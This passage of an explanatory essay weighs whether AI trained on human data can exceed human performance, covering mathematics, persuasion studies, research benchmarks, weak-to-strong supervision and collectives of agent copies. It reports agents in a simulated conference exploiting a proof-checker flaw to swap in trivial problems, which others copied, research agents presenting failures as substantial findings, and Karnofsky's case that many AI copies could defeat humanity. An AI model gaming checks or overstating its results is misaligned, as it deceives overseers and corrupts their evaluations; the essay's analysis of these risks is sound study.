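None of these results isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The models were also pretrained on human mathematics and reasoned at length, and some worked in large groups with tools. All of the results are compatible with Pachocki's view that later training mostly draws out what pretraining created. To test that view, researchers would have to give the pretrained model the same tools, checker and number of attempts, and see how many of the problems it solved. OpenAI hasn't named the model behind the 722 manuscripts or published its prompts, so outsiders can't make that comparison.

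The results are still strong evidence on the broader question, because they show that pretraining, reinforcement learning and search, combined with a reliable checker, can produce mathematics that nobody could produce before.

### Programming contests and hacking exercises

Programming has equally clear rewards, but models have mostly been compared with particular groups of people. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems within the five-hour limit, while the best human team solved eleven. However, the teams were made up of students, and contest problems are short and well defined. At the end of 2025, the best model still failed nearly half of the problems in the harder LiveCodeBench Pro benchmark.

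Hacking exercises also give an automatic reward, because a model succeeds when it recovers a hidden piece of text. The tasks in Cybench come from competitions, and at least one human team solved each of them. A perfect score would show unusual range and speed, but it would not show that a model could break into a system that had defeated every expert. Both fields therefore provide good evidence that models exceed most people on checkable tasks, but weaker evidence than mathematics does that they exceed everyone.

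### How much human knowledge each system began with

| Result | Compared with people | Human knowledge at the start |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Beats everyone | The rules, the shape of the board and its symmetries |
| AlphaEvolve's matrix method | Better than any earlier published general method | Human text and code, a starting program and a scorer |
| FrontierMath | Probably beats any individual, though people had solved every problem | Human text |
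| 2025 programming contest | Beat every student team | Human text and code |
| Cybench | Beats most people, though teams had solved every task | Human text and code |
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | Solved a problem that had defeated everyone, if the proof stands | Human text, including stored material from the internet |
| Riemann hypothesis | Solved a problem that had defeated everyone | Human text, and a mathematician who chose the approach |
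| Yang–Mills, first half | Solved a problem that had defeated everyone | Human text, including an unfinished line of proof from the 1980s |

Only AlphaGo Zero surpassed human performance while starting with almost no human knowledge, and it did so in a game with a few simple rules. The language models surpassed human performance in mathematics by starting from human writing. Human data clearly did not limit them to human performance on these problems, but they may still depend on it for ideas about where to look for solutions.

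The Yang–Mills problem offers a way to test whether models can supply missing ideas themselves. OpenAI's proof of the first half builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, a physicist who helped write the official problem statement, thinks ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished that half by the 1990s. The second half, known as the mass gap, is to prove that the theory predicts no massless particles. Witten knows of no comparable groundwork for it and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model proved it soon, without a mathematician choosing the approach, that would be much better evidence that models can supply such ideas.

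## Do the gains reach tasks whose results cannot be checked automatically?

Most of the work a superintelligence would have to do well cannot be checked automatically the way a proof can. No program can determine whether a company should enter a new market, whether a scientific question deserves two years of work, whom a manager should promote, or whether a chapter is any good. In medicine and ecology, experiments can settle questions, but some take years. A human-data ceiling is most plausible in fields like these, because developers have to train models for them mostly on human writing and opinion.

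### What a model learns from human judges

Suppose a software project is late and a model offers two plans. Plan A doubles the number of engineers, and Plan B keeps the same team but drops a third of the features. Plan A would finish in fourteen months and Plan B in nine, because the new engineers would need months of help from the old ones. Most managers would still choose Plan A, because they would expect more people to get more done and would not have to disappoint a customer.

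If plan B works better but 80% of judges choose plan A, a reward model trained on their choices scores A about 1.4 points above B, and reinforcement learning makes plans like A more common. Hiring more judges doesn't help if they make the same mistake. The language model may have learned from engineers' writing that B works better, but this training would still teach it to recommend A.

Random mistakes do less harm. Suppose a judge's score is a plan's true quality plus an error unrelated to quality, and both follow bell curves of the same width. A plan that scores four points above average is then expected to be only two points better than average. Rewarding higher scores still improves the plans, but their quality rises only half as fast as their scores. If the errors have three times the variance of the quality, quality rises a quarter as fast as the scores.

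The "impenetrable ceiling" that Silver and Sutton describe therefore appears where judges consistently prefer the worse plan or can't tell good work from excellent work, not wherever judges are imperfect. Training can also make judges' errors matter more if learning what impresses them is easier than learning to write better plans.

### Persuasion

Persuasion succeeds when it changes the listener's opinion, so a human judge can't be wrong about success in the way the managers were. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and rated it again. The table shows how much further opinions moved than after a chat unrelated to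 politics.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

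The AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI's performance is still superhuman, since people can't type that fast, but it isn't evidence of better arguments.

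In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The effects on political opinions also faded. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

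The researchers got these results by giving instructions to general models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, without training them on outcomes. The instructions still included some feedback from outcomes, because they drew on earlier experiments that had shown which strategies changed the most minds. The developers' training on human preferences may also have helped, since people tend to prefer answers they find convincing.

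The same experiments give reason to doubt human judges in other fields. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A developer who rewards a model for convincing people like these does little to encourage accuracy.

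### Research judgement

Judging work is often easier than producing it. Most people can recognise a good joke that they couldn't have written. If the same holds for research, people could train a model to do better research than their own by judging its work. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how well agents do research now. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed what the agents wrote.

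The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed directions close to the authors' own, but ruled them out using small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as substantial findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

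Over dozens of rounds of revision, AI reviewers never recommended accepting either paper, and they raised many of the objections that the human authors made later. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. For these models too, judging research was easier than producing it. A developer could use the reviewers' verdicts as a reward, and agents might improve until the reviewers no longer found faults, but improving further would require better reviewers.

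Two papers are a small sample. The authors also knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but companies have since released stronger models. The agents received criticism during the test but were not trained on it, so the study can't show whether outcome feedback would have improved their judgement.

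#### Written criteria

Another way to judge such work is to break the judgement into many small questions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) did this for one part of research judgement, choosing the next experiment. It used 20 decisions from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each agent saw what the laboratory knew at the time and had to choose the next step. The agent's score was the share of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria that its answer met.

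GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the next best model met fewer than 30%. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the agents had the necessary knowledge, so their main difficulty was seeing which part of it mattered. The scores are low partly because the team reworked any task that a model passed too easily.

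Developers can also use criteria like these as a reward, with an AI judge checking them one by one. This is practical to repeat millions of times and probably more consistent than one overall opinion. But the criteria in LabBench are based on what the laboratory decided, not on what the experiment later showed. An agent that thought of a better experiment would fail many of them and might score the same 40% as a confused agent. Training on such criteria could bring a model up to the level of the scientists who made the decisions, but it would discourage going beyond them.

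#### An idea that nobody had thought of

Experts can sometimes recognise an original idea without being able to tell whether it is right. Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026) retells a case from *Nature* involving Co-Scientist, a Google system that generates hypotheses. Anna Pertl, a doctoral student, asked it for ways to attack MYC, a protein overactive in most cancers. Overnight, the system reviewed more than 700 papers, generated 108 strategies and rejected all but one.

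The remaining strategy was to stick together the clusters of proteins that switch on the gene, whereas others had been trying to dissolve them. A colleague of Pertl's said they had never thought of anything like it. But before the run, Pertl and the colleague had spent almost an hour correcting how the system had interpreted the question. When Pertl later repeated the request with the time limit and budget of a doctorate, the system produced no viable hypothesis.

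If developers rewarded the system according to experts' opinions of its ideas, it would learn to produce ideas that sound original and plausible to experts, but only experiments can show which of those ideas work.

### Models supervised by weaker models

If models become better than their judges, it matters how much a weak judge can still teach a strong model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by replacing the human judge with a small model. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers, which gave the highest performance they could expect from it. Their measure was

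gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of better methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tests | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, by rewarding confidence in the student's own answers |
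| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, and over 40% for some small gaps | Better when models of intermediate size passed the labels on |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10% | Intermediate models gave no improvement |

A student can outperform its supervisor because it has already learned much of what it needs in pretraining. The labels mostly tell it which task to do, and the supervisor's mistakes are hard to copy. But if it trains long enough, it learns the mistakes too. With unlimited training data, it would copy the supervisor perfectly and so perform no better. On the preference task, students much larger than their supervisors began to get worse before finishing one pass through the data.

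That task was also the closest to how companies train chatbots, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models. Even their better results came from a problem easier than supervising a superhuman model. The student's pretraining text showed people doing these tasks well, so the labels could draw out human-level skill it had already learned. Human judges' mistakes may also be easier for a language model to imitate than a small model's mistakes.

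*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces some of these limits mainly to the quality of the supervisor and the training objective, and warns against training for too long. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. Disagreement with the supervisor is therefore sometimes a sign of success, although ordinary training penalises it.

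In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 look for better methods. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of chat preferences. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming.

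The agents had help that a real weak judge couldn't give, so this result may not solve the problem that Burns and colleagues faced. A program with the correct answers scored each attempt, and the agents could see the scores. The two models were also small, with half a billion and four billion weights. When the team tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's own preferences. The experiment shows how quickly AI can improve a method when it gets a reliable score, but it provides little evidence that weak judges can train the best models.

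### Learning from real results

The grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton propose avoid the judge's mistakes because they depend on what actually happens. Forecasting tournaments, for example, can score forecasts without anyone judging the reasoning. A common measure is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, while forecasts of 50% and 90% both have an expected score of 0.25.

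This score still rewards improvement after a model passes the best human forecaster. Developers can avoid waiting for results by using events that happened after the model's training text was collected, but they must keep later documents away from the model, and they need questions with clear answers. A model that can predict who will win an election may still not know how to run a winning campaign.

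Learning which of two strategies works better takes many trials. Suppose one succeeds half the time and the other 60% of the time. By the usual statistical standards, showing the difference reliably takes nearly 400 trials of each. A large online shop can show each of two advertisements to 400 customers within minutes. A laboratory might need months to run 800 experiments, and a company makes only a few decisions a decade about which markets to enter.

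According to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*, Turner expects models' strategic thinking to improve if they get tasks "like running a company". That could work if AI ran thousands of small online businesses with monthly profits. Running them would teach a model much less about decisions that take ten years to succeed or fail. Simulated companies would provide faster results, but those results would be only as reliable as the simulation.

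Laboratory science is similarly limited by slow results. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Infobae reports that the chemist Anton Sinitskiy also sees validation as the bottleneck, because a machine can propose anything but proving it is still slow.

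#### The trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could help beginners do real laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little experience worked alone on tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

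Among people with AI, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, which was not a significant difference. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. Their 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a modest harm and a large benefit.

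The models dated from mid-2025, more than a year before the best ones in LabBench. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, but that doesn't show that beginners would now succeed.

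The participants could see whether their cells had survived and try again as often as they liked, but the models were not trained on those results. The trial also measured how well AI teaches beginners, so it can't show what an AI system could do after learning from thousands of its own experiments. It is better evidence that high scores on biology tests don't automatically lead to success in the laboratory.

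### From AI research to every other field

The forecasts for 2027 depend on whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon match or outperform top experts at everything else. The AI Futures Project argues that it could, partly because a better AI researcher can look for ways to give models the abilities they still lack, including learning from less data. In the project's model, progress after full automation comes mainly from better research taste, and that progress keeps speeding up if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

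Two of the forecasters also give reasons from outside the model. Kokotajlo points out that over the past decade AI has overcome one supposed limitation after another. Lifland expects automated chip production and a more automated economy to speed up the last stage. In December 2025, he gave a 60% chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of fully automated programming, compared with 43% in the model.

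However, the model largely assumes that gains in AI research carry over to other fields. It simulates AI research, then converts the result into general ability using a method that the AI Futures Project itself calls "very rough". It also assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland set his own dates later partly because data might become a bottleneck. Kokotajlo said the two limitations he found especially plausible were in continual learning and in learning from less data.

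In November, the project moved its dates earlier because of METR's report. Tadepalli points out that the report has no evidence about this step. People with long timelines object that other fields need data that AI research can't produce, such as how patients respond to a treatment or how rivals respond to a price cut. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck "generally plausible", but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a side.

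*Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025) argues that pretraining improved models in many fields at once because the internet contains text about all of them. Reinforcement learning, it argues, needs many tasks with right and wrong answers for each kind of work, and such tasks are much rarer than text. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026) takes recursive self-improvement seriously but denies that any milestone in a company's laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

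Models could still come to need less outside data as AI research improves. If a model needs 10,000 decisions with known results to master a field, and the field produces 1,000 usable ones a year, collecting them would take ten years.

| Data needed, compared with today's methods | Decisions needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10,000 | 10 years |
| A tenth | 1,000 | 1 year |
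| A hundredth | 100 | 5 weeks |

People can learn from little data. A good executive may have made only a few dozen major decisions. A superhuman AI researcher might find a way for models to learn from as few examples. But if each decision takes five years to succeed or fail, collecting the results of 100 new decisions takes at least five years, however efficiently the model learns. Existing records could shorten the wait, but they cover only what people have tried.

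If skill carried over from checkable tasks, models would need less outside data. The evidence that it does is mixed. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were excellent at engineering but judged research poorly, so their engineering skill had not carried over. But the hints in LabBench suggest that models already know more than they use, and better training might teach them to use it. METR's staff also rated the newest models' designs for AI evaluations higher than those from a year earlier, though still not useful.

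None of these studies isolates the effect of training on checkable tasks. To measure it, a developer could take two copies of a pretrained model, give only one reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming, and have experts blindly compare the research proposals and business plans the two models write. A large gain would support the AI Futures Project's view. If the gain were small, a superhuman AI researcher would probably extend its abilities first to work with plentiful records or quick results, such as contract law and advertising. It would take longer to surpass the best people at drug development or corporate strategy, which a superintelligence would also have to master.

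## Would systems held at human level still add up to superintelligence?

A ceiling set by human data would limit how well a single AI system thinks, but not how fast it works or how many copies a company runs. Organisations already do things that none of their members could do alone, as when a company of ordinarily talented engineers designs an airliner. So even if every AI system stayed at the level of a good expert, enough of them working together might count as a superintelligence.

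### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster" (EA Forum, *Speed superintelligence*). A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains (EA Forum, *Collective superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks much better (EA Forum, *Quality superintelligence*).

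If a proof would take a good mathematician forty years, a speed superintelligence could follow the same reasoning and finish in a month. A collective superintelligence could split the proof into 500 smaller results and give each to a different member. A quality superintelligence could find a short proof using an idea that no mathematician would have had. Only quality superintelligence requires thinking better than a person, so the other two remain possible even if AI can't do that.

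Making systems faster and adding more of them help with different kinds of work. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, notes that a collective is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts, and that it improves with more members or better organisation. When each step depends on the one before, extra members mostly wait, and only speed helps.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a demanding standard for superintelligence. It must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and it must finish in about a tenth of the time. The researchers think a collective of AI systems might meet this standard even if each system stayed near human level.

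### What 30,000 agents would add up to

In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If each agent worked as well as a good human expert, which today's agents don't, and N workers did N^λ times the work of one, the agents' combined output would depend on λ, the discount for parallel work in the feedback equation. The values of λ used below, 0.5 and 0.3, are assumptions, not measurements of how groups of agents perform.

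| Step | Basis | Output if λ is 0.5 | Output if λ is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 agents at human speed and hours | Reported number, assumed quality | 173 experts' work | 22 |
| Working 8,760 hours a year instead of 2,000 | Assumes no interruptions | 760 | 97 |
| Thinking ten times as fast | Assumed speed | 7,600 | 970 |

Longer hours and faster thinking escape the discount, so they multiply the output in full.

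The discount in the first row applies to people too, so 30,000 human experts would do only 173 times as much as one. The agents' advantage over an equally large human organisation therefore comes entirely from the other two rows, a factor of 44. Whatever the value of λ, they would need about 12 weeks for a problem that took 30,000 people ten years, which is well within Genewein and colleagues' limit of about a year. An employer could not match that speed by hiring, because it would need about 58 million human experts if λ is 0.5, and nearly 9 billion, more than the number of people alive, if λ is 0.3.

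Anthropic's actual speedup is much smaller. If it employs 1,000 human researchers, adding 30,000 equally good ones, even at human speed, would make research 5.6 times as fast with a λ of 0.5 and 2.8 times as fast with a λ of 0.3. METR estimated the company's total speedup at about twofold, so current agents must fall well short of experts, or a shortage of chips for experiments must limit them, or both.

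Output would grow more slowly than the number of agents. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI systems companies can run could grow about 25-fold a year. That would multiply output by 5 a year if λ is 0.5, and by 2.6 if it is 0.3.

### The case that copies are enough

The economist Robin Hanson explores an extreme version of this idea in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines that engineers scan human brains and run them as software emulations, or ems, which think no better than the people they came from. But a typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a person, most ems are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people, and the economy doubles about every month. Hanson derives this from standard economics rather than experiments. His ems also inherit the human ability to learn on the job, which current models lack.

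Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a similar argument about AI in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022). He estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year, because training takes far more computation than running the trained system. If training takes 10³⁰ operations and running a copy takes 10¹⁴ per second, the computation used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 320 million years), or about 320 million copies for one year. Karnofsky argued that this many copies could defeat humanity even if none were smarter than a person. Defeating humanity is an easier test than superintelligence, though, since an army can win a war without being better than its enemy at medicine or mathematics.

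AI copies would also have advantages that human colleagues lack. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company can copy a system's memory along with its code. It could train one copy as a tax specialist and start a thousand more that afternoon, whereas a thousand people would each need years of training. They also note that maintaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. A company that already had AI researchers might be able to run 18 times as many within hours by moving chips from other work.

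In late 2026 Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, discussed the possibility of many narrow AIs acting as one. No member of the group would need a human's range of abilities. One system might read contracts, another design experiments and a third forecast prices, while others divided up the work and combined the results. If the group covered virtually every cognitive task well enough, it could be a superintelligence without any member being an AGI. Such a group would be harder to run than copies of a general expert, because whichever system combined the results would have to judge work it couldn't do itself.

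Copies may also pursue a common aim more easily than people do. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if a few companies each ran a million copies of their best few models, there would be "basically 10 minds". He worried about whose values those minds would have. Shared values would make the copies easier to coordinate, but would also leave them with only about ten independent points of view.

### What happens when researchers add agents

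In most experiments so far, adding agents improves performance at first and then reduces it. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found this pattern in groups whose members all ran on one model. On abstract algebra and formal logic, accuracy fell by 27.45% when the number of Llama-3.1-70B agents rose from one to eight, because they repeated information and followed conflicting lines of reasoning. On factual questions, larger groups sometimes recovered part of the loss by contributing different knowledge. The amount of text the agents processed grew with the square of their number. At that rate, 30,000 agents would process 14 million times as much text as eight.

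*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested agents that could help one another without losing anything themselves. When the group grew from 10 agents to 20, most models finished more tasks in total, but their efficiency at passing work along fell, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini, as agents struggled to handle requests and hand in finished work on time.

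*Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (2025) tested its own coordination system with up to 1,000 agents. Performance grew almost in proportion to the number of agents up to 500. Beyond that, reaching agreement took most of the running time, and people occasionally had to break deadlocks. The success rate fell from 95% with 10 agents to 84% with 1,000. A team's test of its own system is weak evidence about other systems, but the losses were much smaller than in the eight-agent experiment.

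Better organisation may explain some of that difference. In his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*, the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He recommended organising programmers like a surgical team, in which one person does the critical work and the others support them. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) applies this structure to AI agents. Adding agents first raised each agent's efficiency and then lowered it, but the surgical-team structure limited the loss.

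If all 30,000 agents talked to one another, they would need about 450 million lines of communication. With one supervisor for every ten agents, and one for every ten supervisors, they would need only about 33,000. Genewein and colleagues think AI groups could work with fewer layers of supervisors than human groups, because an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that coordination helped less when a single agent was already good at the task, which suggests that groups of expert-level systems may gain less from working together. The study tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Overhead from coordination seemed to hurt performance on tasks that required many tools, and errors spread further when no central agent checked the results.

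None of these experiments resembles a company of 30,000 experts, because they used smaller groups, and several used models from 2024 or 2025. They do show that a fixed λ is too simple. Under the formula, eight agents should do more than one with any positive λ, but on the logic questions eight did worse. A company, though, would give its agents thousands of separate jobs instead of putting them all on one logic question. These jobs need little coordination, so little of the agents' output would be lost. For a large project, someone first has to find the separate jobs. *Agents running in parallel get there faster* compares this to the difficulty a manager has in dividing complex software among engineers.

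OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which about 10,000 agents produced in 88 hours, suggests that very large groups can make progress on a single hard problem. We can't tell how much the group's size contributed without a comparison with a smaller group.

### Ideas that no copy has

Dividing work among copies of one model doesn't help if they all miss the same idea. The copies have had exactly the same training, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake they all make. Suppose a field needs an idea that a good expert would have once in a million years of work. The 30,000 agents, each doing 44 years of work in a year, would together do 1.3 million years' worth annually. If they thought independently, there would be a 73% chance that at least one of them had the idea within a year. If their shared training led them all to dismiss it, the chance would be close to zero however many agents there were.

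Real copies would fall between these cases. Different instructions, random choices and different work histories make their thinking diverge, but perhaps not by much. Genewein and colleagues say human groups gain from working in parallel and from having members with different specialities, but they consider it an open question how much copies of one model can gain from such differences. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that deep breakthroughs are more likely to come from groups of agents that think differently than from one superintelligent agent. Their argument supports collective superintelligence but weakens the case for building it from identical copies.

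A group that shares information quickly can also spread bad ideas quickly. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a fault in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

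What copies can achieve together also depends on which abilities the ceiling rules out. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis close to Silver and Sutton's, an "abstraction barrier" that keeps models trained on human writing from forming new concepts. They think it highly improbable that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science could work out general relativity. If models can't form new concepts, adding copies won't give them that ability. But human minds went from Newton's *Principia* to general relativity in 228 years. If human-level AI systems could form concepts as scientists do, a large and fast group of them might make similar progress much sooner. A ceiling at the level of the best scientists would therefore restrict AI much less than one that limited it to the knowledge those scientists had written down.

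### Waiting for results

The 44-fold advantage also assumes that the agents never have to wait. Faster thinking doesn't shorten any part of a ten-year project spent waiting for cells to grow, machines to run or patients to recover.

| Share of the ten years spent waiting | Time the agents need | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 weeks | 44 times |
| 5% | 9 months | 14 times |
| 20% | 2.2 years | 4.6 times |
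| 50% | 5.1 years | 2 times |

To be ten times as fast as the human group, the agents could spend at most about 8% of the original ten years waiting. Much of mathematics would fall well below that limit, but drug development would exceed it.

AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but still take time and chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would double the overall pace of AI progress. If the same relationship held at higher speeds, making them 44 times as fast would make progress only about five times as fast.

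People can be a bottleneck too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a future in which people still choose the direction of the work, but a company of 100 could do the work of 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Each person would be responsible for the output of about a thousand workers, and checking each worker's output for two minutes would take 33 hours a day. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. AI reviewers would reduce the delay, but they might share the AI workers' blind spots.

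A large group can avoid some waiting by running experiments at the same time. A chemist who tests twenty compounds one after another, each for a month, needs twenty months, but a group with twenty sets of equipment could test them all in one month. This doesn't work when the result of one experiment determines what to try next, and it can't shorten a single long experiment.
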